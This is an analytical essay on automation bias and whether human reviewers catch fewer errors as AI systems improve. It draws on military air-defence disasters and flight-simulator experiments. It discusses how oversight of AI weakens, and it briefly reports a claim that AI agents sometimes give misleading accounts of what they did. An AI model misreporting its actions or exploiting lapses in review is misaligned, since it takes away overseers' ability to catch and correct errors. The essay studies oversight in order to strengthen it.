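# Automation bias among analysts as evidence about human oversight of advanced AI

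## What human review is meant to do, and how automation bias can defeat it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output more than its accuracy warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert synthesis for governments, finds evidence of it in aviation, medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted work. Automation bias matters for AI policy because many plans for using AI safely rely on human review, in which a person examines a system's output or proposed action and can correct or stop it.

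Suppose an intelligence analyst starts the morning with 400 intercepted messages. A language model has ranked them and written a two-page summary of the ones it rated important. The most important message, an order to move fuel to a forward airfield, is missing from the summary. The analyst reads the summary, opens three of the messages it cites, sees that they match what it says, and approves it.

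The summariser is a decision-support system, which is software that recommends an identification, ranking or action to a person who decides. The analyst has made an error of omission, which means failing to act because the system raised no alert. If the model had misread a training notice as a mobilisation order and the analyst had sent out a warning because of it, that would have been an error of commission, which means following a wrong alert or recommendation. The psychologist Linda Skitka used both terms in a report for NASA (Skitka, in *Automation*), and they have been standard since.

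Neither error proves automation bias on its own. An analyst who trusts a summariser that is right 99 times in 100 will sometimes approve a bad summary, and may still be relying on it about as much as its accuracy warrants. Showing bias requires comparing the analyst's reliance with the system's accuracy, or identifying evidence that the analyst had and discounted, such as a satellite photograph of the fuel trucks.

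Automation complacency means checking an automated system's work less often or less well than the situation requires. An analyst who used to open thirty messages per summary and now opens three may have become complacent. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for that attention. The review found both in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

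People also err in the other direction, rejecting correct advice because it comes from a machine or because they don't trust it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion*, which reports five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers predicting how well business students would do. Some watched the model make 15 forecasts, including errors, before choosing which forecasts would determine their bonus. The model outperformed the humans in every study, yet people who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human.

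### Three jobs for a reviewer

Rules that put a person into an automated process often leave that person's role undefined. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how the law uses such people, lists nine possible roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the people it affects, taking the blame, slowing things down and preserving jobs. Several of these have nothing to do with accuracy. For judging AI oversight, most of the roles fit under three functions: catching errors, exercising judgment or authority, and carrying responsibility.

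Michigan's unemployment agency provides a rough example of the first. Its MIDAS system flagged people for welfare fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began to garnish their wages and tax refunds if they didn't answer, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues recount that a later audit found 93 percent of these findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those in which a human reviewer had taken part. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure what the reviewers contributed, and 44 percent is a dreadful error rate for a reviewed process. Still, the gap suggests why people turn to human review when a system is bad.

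A reviewer may also be there to supply judgment or authority, which can mean changing an output that contains no factual mistake. For example, a medical system might recommend a treatment on the assumption that a blood transfusion will be available if needed. A physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness should overrule the recommendation, and needs the power to do so. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists the belief that operators always have this power as a common mistake. Its example is the algorithm that England's exams regulator used in 2020, which gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

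Carrying responsibility means answering for the result, and it can fall on someone who had little chance of preventing the harm. When the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship in 2017 and ten sailors died, two helmsmen had lost track of which station was steering, partly because the notice on the screen was so small. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, and nobody responsible for the navigation system faced any known consequence. *Humanwashing* (2026), an essay on nominal oversight, warns that placing a person in the process for show lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid accountability for the harm.

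The analyst's signature did two of these jobs. It showed that someone with the proper authority had approved the summary, and it made someone accountable for it. But the analyst didn't notice the missing message. Research on automation bias is mainly about this failure to catch errors, and so is the worry that review gets worse as systems improve.

The phrase "human in the loop" adds to the confusion. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts Baum and Laux's distinction between a person *in* the loop, without whose contribution the process produces no output, and a person *on* the loop, who stands outside the normal process and can change or block its output. Requiring an analyst's signature puts the analyst in the loop, but it guarantees only that they approved the output, not that they checked it.

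### Error rate, catch rate and what gets through

Some notation makes the worry exact. Let the error rate, p, be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them. Let the catch rate, q, be the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects. The uncaught error rate is then the share of all outputs that are wrong and pass review:

uncaught error rate = p × (1 − q)

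If a system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and the reviewer catches 40, then p is 5 percent, q is 80 percent, and 10 errors get through, or 1 percent of all outputs.

Catching an error takes more than noticing it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as a cycle of monitoring, deciding and intervening, and an error can get through at any of these stages. A reviewer who notices something odd but lets it go, or who has no means of stopping the action, lowers q just as an inattentive reviewer does.

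The numbers also depend on what counts as one output. Counting each message gives one mistake in 400, an error rate of 0.25 percent, while counting only the summary gives an error rate of 100 percent, because the one summary the system produced that morning was wrong. The formula does not weight errors by the damage they do, and the one omitted message may matter more than a hundred misspelt place names.

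A high q is not always a good sign, since a reviewer could reach 100 percent by throwing out everything and redoing the work. Several researchers therefore use signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer tells a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts how often people follow correct and incorrect advice, then uses those counts to measure separately how well they tell good advice from bad and how readily they accept advice of either kind. The catch rate corresponds roughly to the share of incorrect advice that people refuse, although refusing a wrong answer does not mean finding the right one. Pressure on reviewers to be sceptical may change only their readiness to accept advice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025)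 identifies this risk in the EU's AI law, whose sole focus on over-reliance could encourage designs that push people to reject sound outputs.

### When systems improve

The question, then, is this: when p falls, does q fall too, and does it fall enough to matter?

There are several reasons to expect reviewers to become somewhat worse at catching errors, and only some of them involve a failing in the reviewer. When errors become rare, people stop looking for them. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say that people find it particularly hard to detect faulty outputs in high-reliability settings. Skill may also decay. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more the machine does, the less prepared the operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this idea to AI agents in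 *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. There is some clinical evidence for this loss of skill. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 percent lower after several months of working with it.

A third reason is that a better model may stop making the mistakes anyone would spot. The reviewer is then left with the subtle ones, so q drops even if attention and skill hold steady. Finally, a sensible reviewer may choose to defer more. In the model in *Beyond AI advice*, once the AI is more accurate than the person, the joint result improves when the person is more willing to take its advice. Some decline in q could therefore be the right response to a better system rather than bias.

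Whether the decline is large enough to matter depends on which of three claims someone is making. They often run together in arguments about oversight:

- Reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as systems improve (q falls).
- More errors get through in total (p × (1 − q) rises).
- Review adds nothing (the results would be as good without it).

The earlier system made 50 errors in 1,000, and 10 got past the reviewer. If a better system makes 20 errors and the reviewer catches 12 of them, q, the share of errors caught, falls from 80 to 60 percent, but only 8 errors get through. More errors would get through than before only if the reviewer caught fewer than 10 of the 20. If the reviewer caught 6, for example, 14 would get through, but removing the reviewer would let through all 20. Judging how far real cases follow this pattern would take a longer comparison of their figures.

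An experiment in Skitka's report shows how much the claims can differ in practice. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, while keeping a moving target centred with a joystick. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the other instruments were always right.

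The aid made students much less vigilant about events it failed to announce. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six such events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68.

By Skitka's figures, a machine that simply carried out the aid's instructions would have scored 88 out of 100, the number of events on which the aid was right. The students correctly handled between five and six of the other twelve, a catch rate of about 47 percent, but mishandled about five of the 88. So a reviewer can catch nearly half of a system's errors and leave the final score almost unchanged. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI system together do better than either alone; here the students and the aid achieved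 it by less than one event in a hundred. The joystick task was competing for the students' attention, and an analyst at a desk might overrule fewer correct outputs. The experiment also compares having an aid with having none, so it doesn't show what happens when a decent aid is replaced by a better one.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single study follows the same reviewers for years while the system they review improves, so the evidence has to come from separate sources with different weaknesses.

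Accident inquiries examine trained people using real equipment with real stakes, and they can show how training and procedure contributed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) does this for air-defence crews. But inquiries follow disasters, not the many occasions when an operator rightly ignored an alarm, so they cannot yield a catch rate. They also struggle to distinguish operators who trusted a system too much from those who had nothing better to rely on. At Three Mile Island in 1979, reactor staff acted on instruments that showed an open valve as closed, and they had no gauge to show whether water still covered the core.

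Experiments can measure q because the experimenter knows which outputs are wrong. They can also isolate causes. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues describe, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. But experiments are artificial. Errors tend to be far more common than in a mature system, and the participants may be students who will never see the task again. Employers can use part of the method in ordinary work through sentinel tasks, which are cases with deliberately planted errors that test or reward a reviewer's attention.

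A mathematical result from the economics of inspection shows how carefully a rational reviewer will look when errors are rare, given assumptions about how much effort attention takes and what the reviewer is paid. Even if the logic is valid, those assumptions may not fit a given office. Usage records, such as logs of how often programmers approve an AI agent's actions, cover a large amount of real work but usually don't show which actions were good. The log entry for an approval is the same either way, so a rising approval rate could reflect complacency or deserved trust.

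Reviewers also need something to check a system's output against. Skitka's students had accurate gauges, and the analyst had the original 400 messages. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make such checking much harder, because they generate intermediate steps faster than a user can review them and sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves, usually with AI assistance. These methods are meant to replace some of the lost means of checking, but the assistance can also be wrong, so a person still has to decide how far to rely on it.

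## Patriot and Aegis: air-defence crews and the 2024 CSET report

Air-defence crews have worked for decades with computers that label approaching objects and can fire missiles at them unaided. Kahn and colleagues compared two of these systems, Patriot and Aegis, in a November 2024 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, to find out what leads people to rely too heavily on automation and where someone could intervene. They sort the causes into three levels: the user's knowledge and trust, the technical design of the system and its interface, and the organisation's training, doctrine and procedures. They conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents or errors, but they think well-adjusted human and technical safeguards remain the best protection available. They exclude time pressure, workload and stress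 from the report's scope, although their military cases involve a good deal of all three.

The 2024 CSET report uses Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to stay attentive, as its user-level case. In 2016 a driver who was watching a film ignored several alerts to keep both hands on the wheel, and died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The US road-safety regulator later examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts, but did not require drivers to have any training. Four months later the regulator opened an investigation into whether the update had worked.

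The design case compares Airbus, which sets hard limits that a pilot cannot exceed, with Boeing, which lets the pilot override the computer's warnings. Kahn and colleagues think either approach can work if the maker applies it consistently and explains it. Boeing failed to do so with new stabilising software on the 737 Max, and two crashes killed 346 people. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and, amid many alerts, did not recognise the stall. Neither example is a clear case of pilots following bad advice, because the 737 Max pilots hadn't been properly briefed on what the software would do and the stall warning on Flight 447 was correct. Automation may still have contributed to the Flight 447 crash by leaving pilots out of practice at flying without it.

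### Similar machines under different rules

The Army's Patriot system defends ground positions and the Navy's Aegis system defends ships. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. Kahn and colleagues show that the two systems have closely matching modes. In manual identification, an operator decides whether a radar track is friendly, unknown or hostile from its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. In automatic identification, the computer assigns the label. In semi-automatic engagement, the computer also picks out the threats, but a person must order the shot, so the operator is "in the loop". In automatic engagement, the computer fires at anything that meets preset criteria unless a person stops it, so the operator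 is "on the loop".

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. The Navy, by contrast, assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, even when the computer could do it. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a bias towards the system in the Army and towards the human in the Navy.

The CSET report's evidence for the Navy's attitude is thinner than its contrast with the Army suggests. The report quotes a training manual's warning that IFF equipment may malfunction. But the manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown that the report uses it to explain. It also instructs sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if they are short of time and have no correct reply.

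The history of the Army's trust in Patriot is better documented, thanks to Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years. According to his *Patriot Wars* (2017), the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where tracks are more cluttered and ambiguous, and the Army originally told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley thinks the Army's self-congratulation made it complacent. It then staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and trained them less.

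Patriot's record in the Gulf War, which Kahn and colleagues call a consistent success, set off a long public dispute. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews that dispute at length. The Army's confidence therefore rested partly on results that experts were still arguing about. The history also shows how a system's good reputation can lower the share of its errors that people catch, even if no individual becomes less attentive, because managers who believe a system is reliable spend less on the people who check it.

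### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft and killed three crew members. (In a third friendly-fire incident, an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery, so the error there was not the battery's.)

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 in the morning on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on the battery crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

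The label was wrong because the software's criteria were very broad. Its programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, which the cockpit instruments did not show.

The crew had few ways to find this out. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly aircraft. The only check left was to wait. The inquiry thought that if they had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado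 as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits when the missile is real may not survive, and the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with training that covered generic threats but not false alarms.

Before the second shootdown, commanders had added a safeguard by telling batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but would not fire until someone had taken a second look. By Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile on a radar, and the officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to be brought to ready. The officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that a battery in automatic mode would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. The battery launched an interceptor, which searched for the nonexistent missile and hit a Navy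 F-18. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the shot in flight, which Hawley considers hindsight bias.

The F-18 and Tornado cases involved different failures of review. In the F-18 case, a person gave what amounted to approval without intending to. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an attack on a track the computer had misidentified. The British account of the Tornado fits that description. A person gave the kind of approval that many plans for AI rely on, and the missile was still fired at the wrong target.

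This was less clearly automation bias than Kahn and colleagues suggest. It was an error of commission, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no other information to check the label on their screen against. The case for bias is stronger for the Army, which had reports of near misses from the Gulf War and later saw similar incidents in tests. Hawley had also warned about the hazards in a 1992 paper, and years later a member of the Army's investigating team said it had predicted everything that happened.

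The official review by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, blamed several problems. The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence units shared too little information, which could leave a battery isolated. The Army had also set Patriot up to run largely automatically, with operators trained to trust its software. This design suited heavy missile attacks, but in about 30 days the batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Board estimated that batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very rare mistake could kill someone.

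How much a crew should trust a "missile" label depends on how many real missiles the enemy fires. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every million observations, and so produces five false missiles in five million observations. If the enemy fires 500 real ones, about 1 percent of the "missile" labels are wrong, and a crew can sensibly trust them all. If the enemy fires nine, more than a third are wrong. The software's error rate is the same in both wars, but its "missile" labels deserve much less trust in the second, and a crew trained for the first has no easy way to notice the change.

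### The Vincennes: correct data, wrong report

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system recorded accurate data.

The ship was in a gun battle with small Iranian boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. One gun had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard that books and loose equipment fell off the desks. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the same airport. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the seven minutes that followed, largely from the ship's data tapes.

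Early in the flight, an operator's IFF query briefly returned a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had to move the query's range setting by hand to follow a target, and the most likely explanation is that the query was still aimed at the airport and picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague added that tag to the track on the large display. The ship's main system recorded only the code that the control tower had given the airliner. One officer stood up and suggested that the track might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand in acknowledgement, but the crew kept treating it as a fighter.

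As the aircraft came closer, another operator began calling out that it was descending and speeding up. It was climbing the whole time, as that operator's own console would have shown. The captain's chief adviser on air threats passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. He later testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The captain was watching the boats on a large display that could not show altitude in real time. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of a possible threat, and the missiles struck the aircraft at 13,500 feet.

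Two Navy medical specialists offered "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation for the altitude reports, meaning that people who are sure of what is happening may reject data that don't fit. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The head of US Central Command thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it would have settled the question either way.

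The Navy had reason to welcome a finding that cleared the equipment, because its leaders had feared for weeks that the disaster would damage Aegis's reputation, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. But sailors on another ship, USS Sides, independently confirmed the airliner's code and its climb, so the central finding about the data is solid. The inquiry is weaker on what the senior officers saw, because investigators could not recover which information the officers had called up on their consoles. Although the inquiry cleared the radar, the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended adding a sign to the large screen to show whether a contact was climbing or descending, and that the defence secretary announced changes to the displays.

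Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes incident as a case of bias against automation, and write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. The inquiry does not support this, because Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that judgment to people. It supplied a correct altitude and a correct code, from which the crew could have worked out that the F-14 label was wrong, but they believed one another instead of checking this data. There is little sign of algorithm aversion, since they did not overrule a correct recommendation. They also gave too much weight to one stray machine reading, the military code, which is closer to automation bias.

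Oversight can therefore fail for reasons other than deference to a machine, and making reviewers more sceptical of the machine will not fix every failure. Such scepticism might have helped the battery in Kuwait if the crew had another source to consult. On the Vincennes it could have made things worse, because the crew needed to pay more attention to their instruments and less to the voices on the internal radio. Someone reviewing an AI system who relies on a colleague's account of what it found could fail in the same way, even if the system's output is correct and on the screen.

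### What a collection of disasters leaves out

All these military cases are in the CSET report because they ended badly. When a crew doubts a false missile track and holds fire, there is no wreckage and usually no inquiry. *Meaning-less Human Control*, another study of air defence, has the same problem. It covers Iran Air 655, the Patriot incidents, and the shootdowns of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

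Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in 2003, of which two, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. That 18 percent is the share of engagements that were wrong after whatever checking took place. It leaves out every false track that a crew rejected, so it gives neither the software's error rate nor the share of errors that crews caught. The same two aircraft would have been hit if the software had produced two false tracks and the crews had caught neither, or if it had produced 200 and the crews had caught 198. A 99 percent catch rate might still not be good enough for a weapon, but it would support a much more favourable view of human review than a rate of zero.

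The Vincennes inquiry does describe some routine work. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, and only two of those challenges went to commercial flights. In one of the two, a British Airways flight turned as USS Halyburton directed and came close to hitting another civilian aircraft. These figures don't provide a catch rate either, because they don't show how often crews first mistook an airliner for a threat and then corrected themselves.

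The closest comparison is USS Sides, which was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same airliner. Two of its crew recalled judging the contact to be a routine civilian flight, and its captain decided it was not a threat. But the Sides had an easier decision because the aircraft was not heading towards it. The captain's reasons also included the limited ability of F-14s to attack ships, so he may not have recognised the aircraft as an airliner.

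The Tornado shootdown shows that requiring human approval does not rule out wrongful attacks. A few such cases can't show how often approval fails, or whether it fails more often as the software improves. They are also weak evidence about causes, because a disaster on this scale usually has many. Ding (2024) examines the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns along with two later cases, and argues that procurement officials' and contractors' decisions about software development were central to all of them, though human error also played a part. The comparison between the Army and Navy can't separate the effect of doctrine from that of other differences, because it covers too few incidents, and they come from two wars 15 years apart with different threats and missions.

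### Whether training, design and policy can fix it

Kahn and colleagues call automation bias tractable because it can be addressed at each of the three levels where it arises. They recommend that organisations set standards for what users must understand, keep designs consistent and explain any departures, and review their policies as the technology changes.

These are sensible proposals, but the report contains little evidence that they work. Tesla's update is the report's clearest example of an attempted repair, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the update's effects were not yet known. They cite the good safety records of Airbus and Boeing as proof that a consistent philosophy works, but those records also depend on maintenance, air traffic control and other safeguards. For Patriot and Aegis, they cite decades of successful use. The report does not compare, for any of these cases,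 how often people caught errors before and after a change in training, design or policy.

Hawley's account of the Army's response after 2003 is more informative and less encouraging. The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added supervision of decisions to fire, and began using incidents like those in Iraq to teach trainees to question the computer's identifications. It did not make training much longer, and its personnel practices still moved people on before they became fully proficient. In later tests of software upgrades, operators still made similar errors, particularly when events did not follow the script. Hawley gives no error rates, so the changes may have made these errors less common.

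The most immediate fix came after the F-18 was lost, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the campaign, so none hit another friendly aircraft. But permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile, and Hawley says it was lucky that there were no more to shoot down.

Hawley doubts that better training alone can make people reliable monitors of a complex system that usually works. The general who asked for the Army laboratory's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The inquiries documented the minute of panic in detail, but not how well the crews had monitored the system in the hours before. Psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring in flight simulators, where they can decide when the automation fails and count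 how often people notice.

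## Flight-simulator experiments on noticing when automation fails

The best-known of these experiments, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation on a personal computer and varied how well an automated monitor worked.

In the main experiment, each person did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep the aircraft inside a rectangle, pumped fuel between tanks to replace what the engines had burned, and watched four engine gauges for abnormal readings. Only the gauge task was automated. The automation normally reset abnormal readings, but occasionally it failed, and the person had to notice the fault and correct it by hand.

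Reliability here means the share of gauge faults that the automation handled. In each ten-minute block, it handled 14 of 16 faults (87.5 percent) at the high level and 9 of 16 (56.25 percent) at the low level. Reliability stayed high for one group and low for another throughout four half-hour sessions. For two more groups, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

People whose automation stayed equally reliable throughout noticed 33 percent of its failures, compared with 82 percent for people whose automation's reliability kept changing. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly every failure regardless of the automation's reliability.

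### Constant reliability is not the same as high reliability

The large difference in the 1993 experiment was between constant and varying reliability. The always-low automation left nearly half the faults uncorrected and so needed close monitoring, yet the group using it did not differ significantly from the always-high group in how many failures it noticed. The groups were small, so a real difference could have gone undetected. The experiment therefore does not prove that people monitor worse as automation gets better, though writers often cite it as proof.

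Other experiments did find that people detect fewer failures when automation is more reliable. May and colleagues (1993) found this when they varied reliability, though even with less reliable automation, people detected fewer failures than those who did the whole job by hand. In 2004 Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson, at the University of Toronto, repeated Parasuraman and colleagues' main experiment as closely as the published description allowed, using an eye tracker and 24 new participants in groups of six. The always-high group noticed fewer failures than any other group, and this time the difference was significant.

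The replication also contradicted the original on one point, because its always-low group did about as well as the groups whose automation switched. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that some unpublished detail of the 1993 procedure explained the discrepancy. Both experiments still found that people do badly when automation is consistently good, which is the case that matters most for AI.

The rarity of failures may be part of why people missed them, but it can't be the whole explanation. When the switching groups' automation was at its high level, they faced the same two failures per ten minutes as the always-high group, yet they noticed more of them in both experiments. The switching groups had usually just spent ten minutes with automation that failed seven times, which gave them a reason to keep looking.

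The 1993 percentages give a rough uncaught error rate for each condition, if each gauge fault counts as one case for the automation to handle:

| Automation | Faults it left, per 1,000 | Share of those that people caught | Uncaught, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always high | 125 | 33% | 84 |
| Always low | 438 | 33% | 293 |
| Switching | 281 | 82% | 51 |

These figures are approximate, because the 33 percent pools both constant groups and the 82 percent averages over good and bad blocks. The first two rows still show that more reliable automation can help a lot when people monitor it poorly. With the always-high system, someone who never checked the gauges would let through only 125 faults in 1,000. To match that, the always-low group would have had to catch more than 71 percent of the faults its system missed.

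The automation in the switching row was worse on average than the always-high system, yet the people watching it missed fewer faults. Nobody would make an engine monitor worse to get this effect, but sentinel tasks try to reproduce it by planting harmless errors.

*Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger and more recent experiment, in which 96 people monitored several automated displays that were 70, 85 or 95 percent reliable. Reliability had almost no effect on how often they detected failures, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally among the displays. They did worse under a heavier workload. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people monitoring several displays initially trust the system as a whole, without forming a separate opinion of each part.

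This result is weaker evidence against the inverse relation than it first appears. In the 1993 experiment and its replication, each participant worked with one level of reliability at a time, whereas Foroughi's participants monitored all three at once. Participants who formed a single opinion of the whole set would have treated the displays alike, but they might still have watched less closely if every display had been 95 percent reliable.

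System-wide trust would itself be a problem for a reviewer who uses several AI tools. A tool that is 70 percent reliable makes six times as many errors as one that is 95 percent reliable, so checking both equally wastes effort on the better tool and lets through errors from the worse one.

### Waiting for a single failure

The "highly reliable" automation in the 1993 experiment failed every five minutes on average, a rate no airline would accept. It failed two dozen times in two hours, so even a participant who noticed only a third of the failures had about eight reminders to keep watching. Operators of real systems may go months without such a reminder.

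Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had people monitor an automated system that failed only once in a session. People watching a complex display were more likely to miss the failure if it came late in the session. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, had participants monitor a simulated aviation display while flying manually, with only one failure in three sessions. Bailey published this work with Mark Scerbo in 2007.

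In Bailey's two studies, realistic levels of reliability severely impaired people's monitoring of automation, and those watching highly reliable systems kept getting worse at it as they gained experience. People also did worse on displays that took more thought to interpret. They trusted the automation more when it was more reliable, and their monitoring declined as their trust increased.

People are especially bad at noticing the first failure of a system that has always worked, and they watch the system more closely afterwards. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. It makes it hard to study how well people notice failures, because participants are no longer naive once they have seen one. Each participant therefore supplies only one observation, so experimenters can measure what share of people noticed the failure but not how often any one person would notice such failures.

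It also means that experiments with many failures probably make human monitors look better than they are. The 33 percent catch rate came from people who knew from recent experience that the automation failed. A reviewer whose job is to stop an AI system from taking one disastrous action will face the first failure after a long run of acceptable actions, and that failure may be the only one that matters.

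### Following a wrong instruction

In the experiments described above, the automation failed by doing nothing, but it can also give bad advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes the standard example, a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues. Pilots faced signs of an engine fire, and an automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Seventy-five percent of them followed the advice, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Among pilots using a traditional checklist, 25 percent made the same mistake.

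People who retell the story often leave out the second number. A quarter of the pilots chose the wrong engine without any automated advice, so the automated checklist can account for a difference of about 50 percentage points, which is still very large. Experience doesn't guarantee protection from such errors either. Jovchevski and colleagues note that Mosier's group found in a later study, from 1998, that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

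In the student experiment described earlier, the aid also gave six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six, and only one student followed none.

In the experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), participants with the aid did better over all 100 events than those without it, so the experiment is poor support for the view that imperfect aids make people worse overall. The published version has caused some confusion because Skitka and her colleagues say in the abstract that participants without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true for the events the aid failed to announce.

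Skitka's longer report for NASA also describes how reliable the students thought the aid had been. Asked afterwards, they guessed about 81 percent for its announcements and 82 percent for its instructions, when the true figure was 94 percent for each. They underestimated the aid and still followed its instructions when accurate gauges on the same screen contradicted it. A survey that finds reviewers suitably sceptical of an AI system may therefore be a poor guide to what they do with its outputs.

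In Skitka's next experiment, adding a second person didn't significantly reduce errors. 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, as pilot and co-pilot. Skitka told the pairs that both members were responsible for monitoring. On average, the crews missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. If two people had each missed 31 percent of the events independently, a pair would have missed only about 10 percent. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do, which may have distracted them from the gauges, but second reviewers in real offices usually have other work too. Of the remedies Skitka tried, only an explicit warning about the two kinds of error made a difference, and it reduced only commission errors.

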